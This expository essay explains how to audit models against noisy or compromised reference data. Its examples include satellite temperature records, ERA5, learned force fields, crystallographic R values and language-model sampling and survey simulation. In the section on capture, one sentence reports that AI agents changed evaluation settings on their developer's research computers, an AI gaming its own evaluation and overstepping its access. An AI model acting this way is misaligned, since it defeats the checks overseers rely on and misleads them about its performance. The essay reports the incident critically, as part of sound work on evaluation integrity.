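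Either the satellites underestimated the warming or they overestimated the increase in water vapour. Santer and colleagues considered an underestimate of the warming plausible, but could not decide between the two, partly because only one group had produced a long enough water vapour record. Their reasoning also assumes that the models get the relationship between the warming and water vapour trends right. This relationship comes from basic thermodynamics, and the models reproduce it well from year to year, but the models are also what the satellite records are being compared with.

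Later corrections did not all favour the models. The US weather agency NOAA had the fastest-warming satellite record of the three main groups, but the next version of that record, from 2023, showed notably slower warming, according to RealClimate's *A NOAA-STAR dataset is born*. *Discovering the causes for model-observation discrepancy in tropical tropospheric warming trends*, an account of a study by researchers in South Korea and Germany, attributes the remaining gap between models and observations mainly to natural variation in the Pacific and leftover satellite errors, but does not rule out model errors. Spencer (2026), in *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*, still argues that the models are at fault.

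### Applying the instrument's errors to the model

An auditor who knows how an instrument distorts what it measures can apply the same distortion to the model's outputs before comparing them with the measurements. Santer and colleagues did this with the climate simulations. For each location, they averaged the simulated temperatures at different heights, weighting each height by the satellite instrument's sensitivity to it. The weights also depend on the surface pressure and on whether the surface is land, ocean or sea ice.

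In the example with a variance of 1.16, the auditor would add a random error with a standard deviation of 0.4 to each of the model's outputs. A perfect model's variance would then rise from 1 to 1.16, and its score would be zero. The variance of the model that had already copied the noise would rise to 1.32, and it would score about 0.004 nats, so the correct model would now have the better score.

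This method cannot recover detail that noise obscures. If the instrument's noise had a standard deviation of 2, a model with a variance of 1.16 would score only 0.00025 nats, and the auditor would need about 17 times as many samples to detect the fault. The method also requires an accurate description of the instrument, so it would not have helped in Ethiopia unless someone already knew about the late reports.

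### Several instruments and a wider test

An auditor who doesn't know the exact form of the error can combine the reference's uncertainty with the model's before judging the difference, as in the CT phantom example. The result depends on how accurate the reference's stated uncertainty is, and ERA5's was far too small in Ethiopia.

Comparing several references gives a separate estimate of the uncertainty. The four satellite trends from 2005 have a standard deviation of 0.05 degrees per decade, which an auditor could not calculate from any one of them. Suppose a climate model predicts 0.25 degrees per decade, with an uncertainty of 0.03. If the auditor treats the Huntsville trend of 0.12 as exact, the prediction differs from it by 4.3 standard deviations. Including the spread between the four records reduces the difference to 2.2.

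However, the spread leaves out errors the references share. The four groups started from much the same satellite measurements, so a fault in those measurements could have affected all four trends. A reference based on a different physical principle is more informative, although the balloons show that different instruments can also err in the same direction.

### Measuring a small subset exactly

Sometimes an auditor can measure a few cases much more accurately than the rest. *Don't Match the Noise* (Farahi and Vashistha, 2026) uses such a subset to correct the MMD, the kernel distance built from three average similarities. The auditor does not need to know how the noise behaves.

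Let x be an output of the model, y the exact value of a reference quantity and ỹ its noisy reading. The auditor has ỹ for all N cases, but knows y only for a random subset of m cases, called the audit sample. The similarities between the model's own outputs need no correction. The other two averages in the MMD become:

- Within the reference: the average of k(ỹ, ỹ′) over all pairs, plus the average of k(y, y′) − k(ỹ, ỹ′) over pairs in the audit sample.
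- Between model and reference: the average of k(x, ỹ) over all pairs, plus the average of k(x, y) − k(x, ỹ) over pairs that include an audited case.

In each line, the second average estimates how much the noise has changed the first. All cases are equally likely to be in the audit sample, as are all pairs of cases, so the estimated change equals the true change on average over all possible samples, and adding it cancels the effect of the noise. Farahi and Vashistha prove that the corrected estimate equals, on average, the one the auditor would get by measuring every case exactly.

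With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the average similarity between outputs of a perfect model in the earlier example is 0.57735. The average is 0.54882 between noisy readings and 0.56254 between outputs and readings, so the uncorrected MMD² is about 0.0011. The corrections raise the last two averages to 0.57735, which brings the MMD² to zero. For the model that copied the noise, the corrections raise the MMD² from zero to 0.0011.

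The corrected estimate is unbiased but has higher variance, because it depends on a small audit sample. Farahi and Vashistha tested it on 500 readings of a quantity with a standard deviation of 1. With noise of 0.4 and fewer than about 40 audited cases, the uncorrected estimate had a smaller total error, because its bias added less error than the correction's extra variance.

They also compared the method with using only the audited values. The corrected estimate was more precise when the noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.5. Once the noise was about as large as the natural variation in the quantity, with a standard deviation of around 1 or more, the audited values alone gave a more precise estimate. The noisy readings then contained so little information that correcting them added more uncertainty than it removed. The crossover point would differ for other data.

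In another experiment, Farahi and Vashistha fitted models to 2,000 noisy readings and measured the squared error of the fitted density. They compared their correction with convMMD, which adds errors drawn from the audit sample to the model's outputs before comparing them with the readings. These are the results for Gaussian noise.

| Audited cases | Corrected MMD | convMMD | Uncorrected MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
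| 200 | 0.0250 | 0.0225 | 0.0292 |
| 300 | 0.0160 | 0.0226 | 0.0292 |
| 400 | 0.0117 | 0.0228 | 0.0292 |

With exact values for all 2,000 cases, the error was 0.0025. The correction improved steadily as the audit sample grew, while convMMD hardly changed. With Laplace noise, which produces more extreme errors, convMMD was still slightly better at 300 audited cases, and the correction became better only at 400. Farahi and Vashistha suggest that modelling the noise directly may be better if the auditor knows its distribution.

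The audit sample has to be random, or the auditor has to know each case's chance of selection and weight it accordingly. Accurate readings from automatic stations at Ethiopia's international airports would not be a suitable audit sample on their own, because they would not represent the highland stations that report late. The audited values also need to be accurate, since any bias in them would carry over into the corrected distance.

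### Deciding which side is at fault

A large distance shows that the model and the reference disagree, but not which of them is wrong. The pattern of the disagreement can help identify the source. Instrument errors often follow the way people collect and process the data, as in Ethiopia, where the jumps were concentrated at one reporting time. The researchers in South Korea and Germany found an artificial break in the satellite record around 2000, shortly after a new generation of instruments was introduced. A disagreement that appears only in certain kinds of weather, whichever instrument is in use, points more towards an error in the model.

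A third source is most useful if it shares no errors with the model or the reference. GraphCast and ECMWF's physics-based model were not fully independent of ERA5, but this made their disagreement with it stronger evidence that ERA5 was wrong. GraphCast learned from ERA5, so shared errors should have brought its forecasts closer to ERA5. If both models had agreed with ERA5, that would have been much weaker evidence that ERA5 was correct.

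The auditor can also check quantities that should change together, such as the temperatures of the ground and the air just above it. The best evidence is a specific cause that explains the details of the disagreement. The late station reports explain why the Ethiopian error occurred in the morning, why it was always warm and why it affected only some days. If the auditor can correct the suspected fault and recalculate the reference, the disagreement should disappear.

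An auditor who looks for errors in the reference only when a model fails will tend to find corrections that favour the model. It is safer to choose the corrections without seeing the model's score and apply them to every model under test. The reference needs checking even when a model passes, because a model that has copied the reference's errors will agree with it. If the evidence doesn't settle whether the model or the reference is wrong, as with the tropical temperatures and water vapour in 2021, the auditor should report the result as inconclusive.

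## How a reference loses its independence

Passing an audit is good evidence for a model only if a faulty model would probably have failed. Suppose an accurate model has a 95% chance of passing, a faulty one has a 5% chance, and the auditor initially considers the two equally likely. A pass then raises the probability that the model is accurate from 50% to 95%. If the reference comes to depend on the model, and faulty models pass 70% of the time, a pass raises that probability only to about 58%.

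A reference's loss of independence is informally called baseline capture, and it includes problems that specialists call circularity, contamination or Goodhart's law. A captured reference may still be accurate, but a model's agreement with it is no longer good evidence that the model is accurate. Capture can happen when the model and the reference share an origin, when developers optimise the model against the reference, when the model's outputs get into the reference, or when the model alters its own evaluation.

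### Force fields tested against their own source

Developers usually train learned force fields on energies and forces from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics. They usually test them on other DFT results too, so a model can score well while sharing DFT's errors. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) calls this "training-evaluation circularity" and instead compares six general-purpose force fields with measurements of about 1,500 minerals, including 75 at extreme temperatures or pressures and 50 in which different elements can occupy the same position in the crystal.

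Each simulation started from the measured crystal structure, at the temperature and pressure of the measurement. If the force field was accurate, the simulated density should have stayed close to the measured one. Mannan and colleagues counted a run as failed if it broke down within 50 picoseconds or produced an error above 100%.

ORB and MatterSim completed every run. MACE and SevenNet completed about 95% of the runs under extreme conditions and about 75% of those with mixed positions. CHGNet and M3GNet failed in more than 85% of cases. The four more reliable models had average density errors of roughly 10% or less, but none met the 2–3% tolerance that Mannan and colleagues give for practical use. UMA and MACE-OMAT, which were trained on far more calculations, still had errors of 5.34% and 6.89%. These averages leave out failed runs, so they make the models that failed often look more accurate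 than they are.

The models did worse on elastic constants, which measure how strongly a crystal resists small deformations. Mannan and colleagues compared these for 100 minerals. Most of the stable models had average errors of 20% to 25% for stretching along one axis, and some errors above 40% for other deformations. ORB's errors were above 80% for every constant, although it had completed every simulation. A likely reason is that ORB predicts forces directly, while elastic constants depend on how the energy curves as the crystal deforms.

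Part of the gap between the models and the measurements comes from DFT itself. For ten of the minerals, Mannan and colleagues also had DFT densities, which differed from the measurements by an average of 2.5%, compared with 5.2% for the models. DFT error can therefore account for at most about half of the models' error on these minerals. However, a model that reproduced DFT perfectly would still have an average error of 2.5%, which is most or all of the tolerance. No test against DFT could reveal that error. Ten minerals are too few to establish how much of the models' error comes from DFT, and Mannan and colleagues call for a systematic comparison.

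For elasticity, most of the error seems to come from the models. Their predictions of calcite's shear modulus, its resistance to a sideways push, were off by 188.6%, compared with 2.0% for DFT. A comparison with DFT would also have exposed this fault if the developers had tested elasticity. The measurements were useful partly because they came from an independent source and partly because they covered properties that the usual tests leave out.

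The training data are also inconsistent, because the calculations apply a correction to iron, cobalt and several other metals only in compounds that contain oxygen or fluorine. This creates two incompatible energy surfaces, and the models have to interpolate between them. Mannan and colleagues blame this for some of the large errors in bonds between common metals. More DFT tests would not expose the problem, because held-out calculations have the same inconsistency and a model that reproduces it gets a better score.

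### Record heat in two analyses

Weather forecasters have a similar problem with ERA5, because the training data of many learned models includes its errors, such as the false morning warmth over Ethiopia. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of reference can change which model does best. They compared two learned ensemble models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of land temperatures in 2022. A temperature counted as a record if it was above the highest ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and time of day.

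ERA5 contained 622,799 records for 2022, and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818. Only 317,268 were in both, which is 51% of the ERA5 records and 40% of the operational ones. Many of the unmatched records fell on similar days in nearby places, but a forecast that was correct according to one analysis could still be a false alarm according to the other.

Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and its outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). Both learned models had been trained or fine-tuned on the operational analysis, and they clearly beat the physics-based ensemble on records when that analysis was the reference. With ERA5 as the reference, the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight UTC. Most of the learned models'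 losses came from records that appeared only in the operational analysis, to which they had given higher probabilities.

GenCast, the research version of WeatherGen, was trained only on ERA5 and showed the opposite pattern. When Wessel and colleagues tested it on forecasts for 2020, it did worst of all the models against the operational analysis but clearly beat the physics-based ensemble against ERA5.

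Researchers commonly score a weather model against the dataset it was trained on or started from, usually for fairness. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis differ systematically, especially in mountains, where the operational analysis has more detail. A model trained on one would therefore score worse against the other for reasons unrelated to its ability to predict changes in the weather. ECMWF's physics-based model also scores worse against ERA5 than against the operational analysis. Scoring each model against its own source is reasonable for comparing forecasting skill. In an audit of accuracy, however, a systematic error in mountain temperatures is a fault, and this practice would hide it.

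Wessel and colleagues also compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. At a lead time of 72 hours, WeatherNext2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 7% better. The improvements had been 24% and 21% against the operational analysis. Some of this drop may reflect capture, but a station also measures one spot while a forecast covers a whole grid cell, and this mismatch adds error to every model's score. The stations were not fully independent, because both analyses use their data, but they are better evidence than either analysis because neither learned model had trained on them directly.

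Changing the reference doesn't always change the result. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, compared forecasts of extreme weather in 2020 and got broadly consistent results whether they used ERA5 or the operational analysis as the reference. They statistically refitted every model's forecasts to the reference at each location before scoring them, which removes constant offsets, and their coarser grid smoothed out much of the mountain detail. Both probably made the results less sensitive to the choice of reference.

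Climate modellers have also used ERA5 as both the training data and the reference. In *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026), eight learned climate models trained only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, and the organisers evaluated them against ERA5, with 2015 to 2024 as the test period. The organisers chose this reference for consistency with the training, while acknowledging that observations only weakly constrain ERA5's rainfall and some of its trends. It works well for comparing the eight models with each other, but less well for comparing them with a conventional climate model, which could not learn ERA5's errors.

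### The free R value

Developers can also weaken a reference by optimising a model against it. Protein crystallographers have dealt with this for decades. They pass X-rays through a crystal and measure the strength of thousands of diffracted beams, called reflections. They then build a model of the atoms' positions, and software refines it to fit the measurements. The same reasoning applies to these models as to neural networks, because both are fitted to data.

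The traditional measure of fit is the R value:

R = Σ | |Fₒ| − k|F_c| | / Σ |Fₒ|.

Here Fₒ is the observed amplitude of a reflection, F_c is the amplitude calculated from the model and k is a scale factor. For example, if three observed amplitudes are 100, 50 and 50 and the scaled predictions are 90, 60 and 45, R is 25/200, or 0.125. Researchers can lower R almost arbitrarily by adding parameters to the model or discarding observations (Kleywegt, 2006, *Model versus experimental data*). Crystallographers used to treat a value below 0.25 as a sign of an essentially correct model. Then researchers deliberately built models with the protein chain in the wrong place and refined several of them to deceptively low R values.

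In *Free R value* (1992), Brünger proposed calculating the R value on a small set of reflections that the software does not use in refinement. *Macromolecular structure determination using X-rays, neutrons and electrons* gives about 2,000 reflections as a typical size for this set. If a change to the model only fits noise, the ordinary R value falls but the free R value does not. Brünger suggested caution with any model whose free R value is above 0.40.

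The free R value is calculated from held-out reflections from the same crystal, so it can't detect an error that affects all the measurements. It also depends on researchers keeping those reflections out of the refinement. The International Union of Crystallography's dictionary entry *Free R factor* says that researchers commonly include every reflection in the final rounds, especially when the data are very detailed. *PDB_REDO* describes software for improving published protein models that also checks for this problem. The software treats a free R value as biased if it is lower than the ordinary R value or much closer to it than expected. *Estimation of the quality of refined protein crystal structures* (2015) confirms that researchers can manipulate both values to make a model look better.

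Some specialists think the free R value is less necessary than it was. *Free kick instead of cross-validation in maximum-likelihood refinement of macromolecular crystal structures* argues that refinement software now keeps bond lengths and angles close to standard values, which prevents the distorted geometry that overfitting used to cause. It also notes that researchers now hold back 5% of the data or less, down from 10% or more. But a chain can have perfect bond lengths and angles and still be in the wrong place, and Brünger had already noted that models with such constraints could misfit the data.

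### Backbone angles as a check and as a target

Crystallographers can also check a model against information from outside the crystal. Only some combinations of the backbone angles φ and ψ are common in proteins. A Ramachandran plot shows a model's angles on a map of these combinations, and validation software counts how many fall in "favoured", "allowed" and "outlier" regions. A model with many outliers probably contains mistakes.

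When measurements are too blurred to determine the angles, refinement software can use the same map to pull the angles towards common values. *Use of knowledge-based restraints in phenix.refine to improve macromolecular refinement* reports that these restraints significantly improved the angle statistics of all 19 low-resolution models in a test set. The restraints can make a model more realistic, but they also make a good angle score much weaker evidence that the model is correct. *Community recommendations on cryoEM data archiving and validation* calls this a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

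The reference map was as accurate as before, but the counts used only part of its information. *A Global Ramachandran Score Identifies Protein Structures with Unlikely Stereochemistry* (Sobolev, Afonine and colleagues, 2020) revived a score from 1997, called Rama-Z, that accounts for the shape of the whole distribution. The score is scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among high-quality structures. A score above 3 or below −3 indicates an improbable backbone, and one between 2 and 3 in either direction is suspicious. Three of the paper's examples follow, with their codes in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of such structures.

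| Structure | Favoured angles | Outliers | Rama-Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5jlh | 93.3% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| 6g2t | 97.6% | 0.4% | 2.5 |
| 1rje | 95.3% | 0.3% | −5.4 |

Researchers used 5jlh as the starting point for 6g2t, which they refined with angle restraints. Judging by the counts, the backbone seemed to improve, but its angles had formed an artificial grid on the plot. In 1rje, nearly all the angles are in favoured regions, but those in the protein's helices lie to one side of the usual peak. Sobolev and colleagues also compared two models of the same protein. The one refined with tight angle restraints had a Rama-Z of 2.4 because its angles clustered too closely around the most common values. The other, based on much more detailed measurements, scored −0.8.

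Rama-Z detects crude restraints because they produce unnatural distributions. But it uses the same angles as the restraints, so software that reproduced the entire reference distribution could get a normal score for a wrong model. *Community recommendations* therefore proposes adding a separate backbone score, called CaBLAM. It also notes that a model's fit to the measurements can help, because optimising both the angles and the fit is usually hard when the model is wrong.

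Clash scores, which measure how often atoms are too close together, may have the same weakness. *CERES* describes a system that refined published models again with current software. The typical clash score worsened from between 5 and 10 to between 10 and 25. The original scores were probably too low because some researchers had made the repulsion between atoms artificially strong. Omitting hydrogen atoms during refinement may also have contributed to the change.

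### Tuning and selecting generative models

Developers can do the same with the outputs of a generative model. In *Calibrating Generative Models* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025), the researchers fine-tuned models to match chosen statistics, such as how often generated proteins contain helices. One of their methods minimises

‖E[h(x)] − h*‖² + λ KL(tuned model ‖ original model),

where h(x) is the list of statistics for an output x, E stands for the average over the model's outputs, h* is the list of target values and λ controls how far the model may move from the original. They matched more than 100 statistics at once. If an auditor later checks the same statistics, a good result shows that the tuning worked, but reveals little about the rest of the distribution.

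Tuning can even make other faults worse. In the earlier molecule, the two angles always have the same sign. Suppose a model chooses the signs independently and makes each angle positive 70% of the time instead of 50%. Then 42% of its outputs have opposite signs, which is impossible for this molecule. If a developer corrects the two frequencies to 50% while changing the model as little as possible in KL divergence, the signs remain independent. Both frequencies then match the reference, but the share of impossible outputs rises from 42% to 50%.

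A reference can also lose its independence without being used for training, if a developer tests many versions of a model against it and keeps the best. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, each with a true distance of 0.100 from the reference, and sampling noise gives each score a standard deviation of 0.010. If the scores are independent, the lowest of the 20 will on average be about 0.081, or 1.9 standard deviations below the true distance. With 100 versions, the gap would be about 2.5 standard deviations. The same bias arises when a developer chooses an image generator by its Fréchet distance.

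If the versions really differ, the one with the best score is probably better than average, but its score will usually still overstate how good it is. Like an auditor's retest of a suspicious region, the final test needs new samples from both the model and the reference, because the developer may have chosen a version that matched chance features of the old reference sample.

### Generated data in the reference

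The Ramachandran reference comes from published protein models, so models refined to match it could eventually become part of it. The reference would then overrepresent typical angles. *A New Generation of Crystallographic Validation Tools for the Protein Data Bank* reports that a widely used version from 1993 had to include every structure in the archive to get 100,000 pairs of angles, and poor structures added noise. As the archive grew, researchers could be more selective. Sobolev and colleagues used 1.6 million pairs from high-quality structures and excluded the parts whose atoms had uncertain positions. This selection limits the feedback, because detailed measurements determine the angles well even without restraints.

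Word frequencies are harder to keep independent. An auditor could use them to check whether a language model overuses certain words, but newer collections of web text include text from language models. Suppose people use a word 10 times per million words and a model uses it 100 times. If the model wrote 20% of a new collection and people wrote the rest, the word's frequency there is 28 per million. The model now appears to use the word 3.6 times too often instead of 10 times, although its behaviour hasn't changed, and a person who uses it 10 times per million appears to use it too little.

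*wordfreq* is a software library that gives word frequencies in many languages. Its developer, rspeer, describes the data as a snapshot of usage up to about 2021 and does not expect to update them. Besides the spread of generated text, *Why wordfreq will not be updated* gives practical and ethical reasons. Website owners and authors have become more defensive about the collection of their text because AI developers train on it, and rspeer did not want to do work that might benefit generative AI.

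Adding a model's outputs to its reference data can eventually turn a failed audit into a pass. If the model's own outputs make up some share of the reference and the rest of the values are correct, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the model and the reference shrinks by that share. The slow-clock model failed because its distance was 0.039 and the limit was 0.016. If its outputs made up 70% of the pooled reference data, the distance would fall to about 0.012, and the unchanged model would usually pass.

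A reanalysis could have the same problem if a weather centre used a learned model to produce the short forecasts that go into it. The model would then get its best scores where observations were sparse and there was the least evidence to support those scores.

A model can also alter its own evaluation. In *AI #195* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI statement that five of the company's agents changed evaluation settings on its research computers in July 2026.

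### Protecting the reference

An auditor can keep the reference sealed, so that developers submit a model and receive only the result. The model itself should have no access to the reference or the scoring software. In weather forecasting, the reference is sealed automatically, because tomorrow's temperatures don't exist when the model makes its forecast. Sealing prevents direct training on the reference, but repeated tests still reveal information about it and give a faulty model more chances to pass by luck. The auditor should therefore limit the number of attempts.

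Keeping a reference secret also prevents outside researchers from finding its mistakes. They were able to investigate ERA5's temperatures over Ethiopia because the data were open. One compromise is to publish each reference after its last use. Secrecy doesn't help when the model and the reference share an origin. If organisers kept ten years of ERA5 secret, those years would still contain the same kinds of errors as the years used for training.

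Withholding observables works better against optimisation. *Structural biology data archiving* recommends asking whether a model explains data and prior knowledge that its builders did not use. Elasticity was such a test for the force fields, and it revealed a serious fault in ORB that the completion rates did not show. The auditor should withhold several observables because, as *Model validation* points out, one can "game" any single measure at the expense of the others.

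Observables withheld from training don't stay unused for long. Mannan and colleagues recommend adding elastic constants to the training of future force fields. This would probably improve the models, but elasticity would then be a much weaker check on them. They also suggest extending the evaluation to properties such as thermal expansion and viscosity, which could replace elasticity as a check if developers leave them out of training. Auditors need to know what developers have already used. *Community recommendations* proposes that refinement software record every type of restraint and that the archive display this information with each protein model. Developers of learned models could keep a similar record of every dataset and statistic they used for training, tuning or selection.

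Using several references helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose three temperature records each have an error with a standard deviation of 1 degree. If the errors are independent, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 0.58 degrees. If half of each record's error variance comes from a shared source, that standard deviation rises to 0.82 degrees, and adding more records of the same kind cannot bring it below 0.71. ERA5, the operational analysis and the weather stations are partly dependent in this way. A stronger check would use stations whose measurements neither analysis had included.

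Dated versions protect a reference against later contamination. An auditor can still compare a language model with word frequencies from 2021, whatever has happened to the web since. But language changes, so a difference from the old frequencies may reflect new topics and words as well as a fault in the model. Old versions are more useful for stable quantities, such as the lifetime of an isotope.

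The auditor can also test for capture by scoring one unchanged model against each edition of the reference. If the scores improve, the reference has moved towards the model. This may be capture, or the editors may have corrected a mistake, as happened when researchers fixed the satellite temperature records. To tell which, the auditor needs to know what changed between editions and whether any of the new data came from the model.

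## Auditing language models against external distributions

The decay law gives the distribution of decay times, but no comparable theory exists for text. How often a sentence should appear depends on who is writing, for whom and why. External references exist for some narrower questions. Probability theory gives the frequencies for a coin flip, surveys measure how people answer particular questions, and a verified copy of a model shows what a service should produce if it runs that model.

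### Coin flips and other known probabilities

A language model writes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a user asks for a coin flip in a new conversation and the model answers immediately, the frequency of heads over many conversations depends on the probability the model gives the token "heads", which ordinary training does not require to be 50%.

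The result also depends on a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales them to sum to one. At a temperature of 1, a model that gives two tokens probabilities of 70% and 30% produces them at those rates. At 0.5, it produces them 84% and 16% of the time, so an auditor has to report the temperature along with the result.

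In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions, from a coin with a 70% chance of landing on 1 to distributions with very long tails. They collected 1,000 draws from each distribution twice, once by asking for a single number in each of 1,000 separate conversations and once by asking for all 1,000 numbers in one reply. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for continuous distributions and the chi-squared test for discrete ones, and counted a p-value below 0.01 as a failure. A perfect sampler would pass about 99% of these tests.

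In separate conversations, 10 of the 11 models failed every test, and Llama 4 Scout passed only the coin test. When the models wrote all the numbers in one reply, GPT-4o passed six of the 15 tests and the median model passed one. At four temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 passed only one test between them in separate conversations.

These are large errors. With 1,000 draws in each sample, a model fails only if the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance exceeds about 0.07, so the slow-clock model, with a distance of 0.039, would usually pass. In separate conversations, five of the models had the same error of 0.32 in the frequency of the coin. Always answering 1 would give an error of about 0.3, so these models probably chose the more likely side nearly every time.

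When a model writes all its numbers in one reply, later numbers can depend on earlier ones and correct an imbalance. GPT-4o's coin flips in one reply matched the reference frequency to within 0.0001, while 1,000 independent flips typically miss by about 0.01. The match could be luck, or the model could have been balancing its counts. The chi-squared test would not detect this balancing, because it ignores the order of the outcomes. A model that wrote seven 1s and three 0s over and over would pass. An auditor who needs independent draws should also check the order, for example by counting how often one 1 follows another.

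### Wording, outside randomness and code

The wording of the request matters too. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked four models to output a 0 or a 1 with a given probability. They tested 101 probabilities, using 100 separate conversations for each, and scored the models by adding up the absolute differences between the observed and stated frequencies. Even a perfect sampler would score about 3, because 100 flips seldom match a probability exactly. Llama 3.1 70B scored 25.4 when the prompt stated only the probability of a 1, and 12.5 when it stated both probabilities. DeepSeek-V3, however, did best of all four wordings tested when the prompt stated only the probability of a 1. Averaged over the four wordings, each model scored about 20, which is an average error of about 20 percentage points per probability.

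Llama 3.1 was much better at judging coin flips than at producing them. When Xiao and colleagues showed it 100 flips from a Python program, it could usually tell which probabilities did not fit them. Its own flips often failed the same check. Asking the tested models to reason before answering did not consistently help.

Their remedy takes some of the randomness from outside the model. A program flips a fair coin for a 1 or a 0 and passes the result to the model, which keeps or rejects it. To produce 70% ones, the model should keep every 1 and 43% of the 0s. This method reduced Llama's average score from 19.8 to 6.1, which is about twice a perfect sampler's score.

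A model that can run code can call a random number generator instead of generating the samples itself, and Zhao and colleagues describe this as the usual practice. Because the samples then come from a software library, the test measures only whether the model wrote a correct program and reported its output accurately. The result does not apply to tasks in which the model makes random choices without code. An auditor should therefore give the model the same tools as its users and record when it uses them.

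Training data are a minor concern with this kind of reference. They include the fact that a fair coin lands heads half the time, and the prompt states the target anyway, but neither is enough to make a model's outputs match that frequency. A bigger problem is that a model might do well on an obvious test of randomness, such as a prompt that begins "You are a random number generator", but not in ordinary work. Zhao and colleagues also asked six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, one per conversation, with the correct answers spread evenly over positions A to D. All six failed. GPT-4o put the correct answer at B 46.8% of the time and at D only 5.5%, so a student who always chose B would get almost half the questions right.

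### Survey answers as a reference

Some researchers and companies use language models as substitutes for survey respondents. They describe a person to the model by traits such as age, education and political party, and ask it to answer as that person would. Real people's survey answers provide a measured reference for checking the model's answers.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models' answers with people's answers to 10 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which covers the United States, and 16 from the World Values Survey (WVS) in 63 countries. One prompt asked for a single answer, and another asked for the probability of each possible answer. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between the models' answers and people's, which has a maximum of 1.

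| Model | GSS, single answer | GSS, probabilities | WVS, single answer | WVS, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.232 | 0.130 |

The last figure is unreliable because 85% of the replies behind it were invalid. All four models did much better when they stated probabilities than when they gave single answers, which resembles the gap between judging coin flips and producing them. Asking for probabilities therefore measures what a model can report about public opinion, while asking for single answers measures how a simulated population would behave.

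A model can match the whole population well and still be very wrong about groups within it. Suppose half of the people in each of two equally large parties support a policy. A model that has everyone in one party support it and everyone in the other oppose it would match the overall result exactly. Chen and colleagues found that models overstated differences between groups in this way. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for people and 60% to 69% for the models.

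The choice of distance can also make a match look better or worse. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports high agreement between models and human security experts on a measure based on JS divergence, but much lower agreement on one based on a chi-squared distance. Suppose 1% of experts choose one of two answers and a model chooses it 10% of the time. The JS divergence is about 3% of its maximum. The chi-squared distance divides each squared difference by the expert proportion and adds the results, which gives about 0.82. The paper's score, 1/(1 + χ²), is then 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match. Neither distance shows the direction of an error, so *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) separately measures whether a model leans towards socially desirable answers.

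### Noise in the survey

A survey covers only a sample of the population, so its results contain noise, which is greatest for small groups. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) measured this noise for the American Trends Panel, a large US survey by the Pew Research Center. They split the respondents in each group into two random halves and computed the total variation distance between them, which is the share of people in one half who would have to change their answers for its distribution to match the other's. The distance averaged 0.079 for groups sharing one trait (such as Republicans), 0.120 for two traits and 0.147 for three.

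GPT-4o-mini's distances from the survey were 0.212, 0.238 and 0.269, between 1.8 and 2.7 times the distances between two halves of the respondents. This comparison favors the model because each half has only half the respondents and both are noisy, which makes the distance between them about twice what a perfect model would score against the full group.

One survey question was about how much people worried about paying bills. In the whole population, 34% answered "a lot", 40% "a little" and 26% "not at all". Among people earning at least $100,000, the figures were 12%, 43% and 45%, a total variation distance of 0.22 from the population. GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers for high earners shifted in the right direction, but by 0.55. On a question about job worries, Hispanic respondents' answers differed from the population's by 0.23, but the model's answers for them were exactly the same as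 for everyone else.

Ignoring sampling noise can lead an auditor to false conclusions. Republican atheists had an average distance of 0.277, which made them seem especially hard to simulate, but Rennard and Xypolopoulos attributed 0.099 of this to the small number of such people in the survey. The remaining 0.178 was below the average for more typical groups.

The eight models tested seldom combined two traits properly. When a prompt described someone as Black and Republican, for example, the errors usually resembled those for one of the traits alone. This happened in 75% to 82% of comparisons, while a model that combined the traits correctly would show the same pattern in only about 40%. GPT-5.5's overall errors were more than a third smaller than GPT-4o-mini's, but it had the same problem just as often.

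### Predictions made before the survey

Survey results are often public, so a model may have seen the reference during training. Rennard and Xypolopoulos point out that memorised results would make a model look more accurate, so the errors they found are, if anything, underestimates. A good score is harder to interpret, because a model could get one either by representing the population well or by reproducing a published table.

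Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ruled out memorisation by recording the model's answers before the reference data existed. They used GPT-4.1 to simulate 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, giving it each person's background and earlier answers. In July 2026 they registered its predictions for 22 new questions, which 1,161 residents then answered in the 2026 survey.

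The aim was to rank the questions, for example from lowest to highest average answer. The table gives the rank correlation between the model and half the respondents, averaged over many random splits, and the typical rank correlation between the two halves. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

| Questions ranked by | Model and half the respondents | Two halves of the respondents |
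|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
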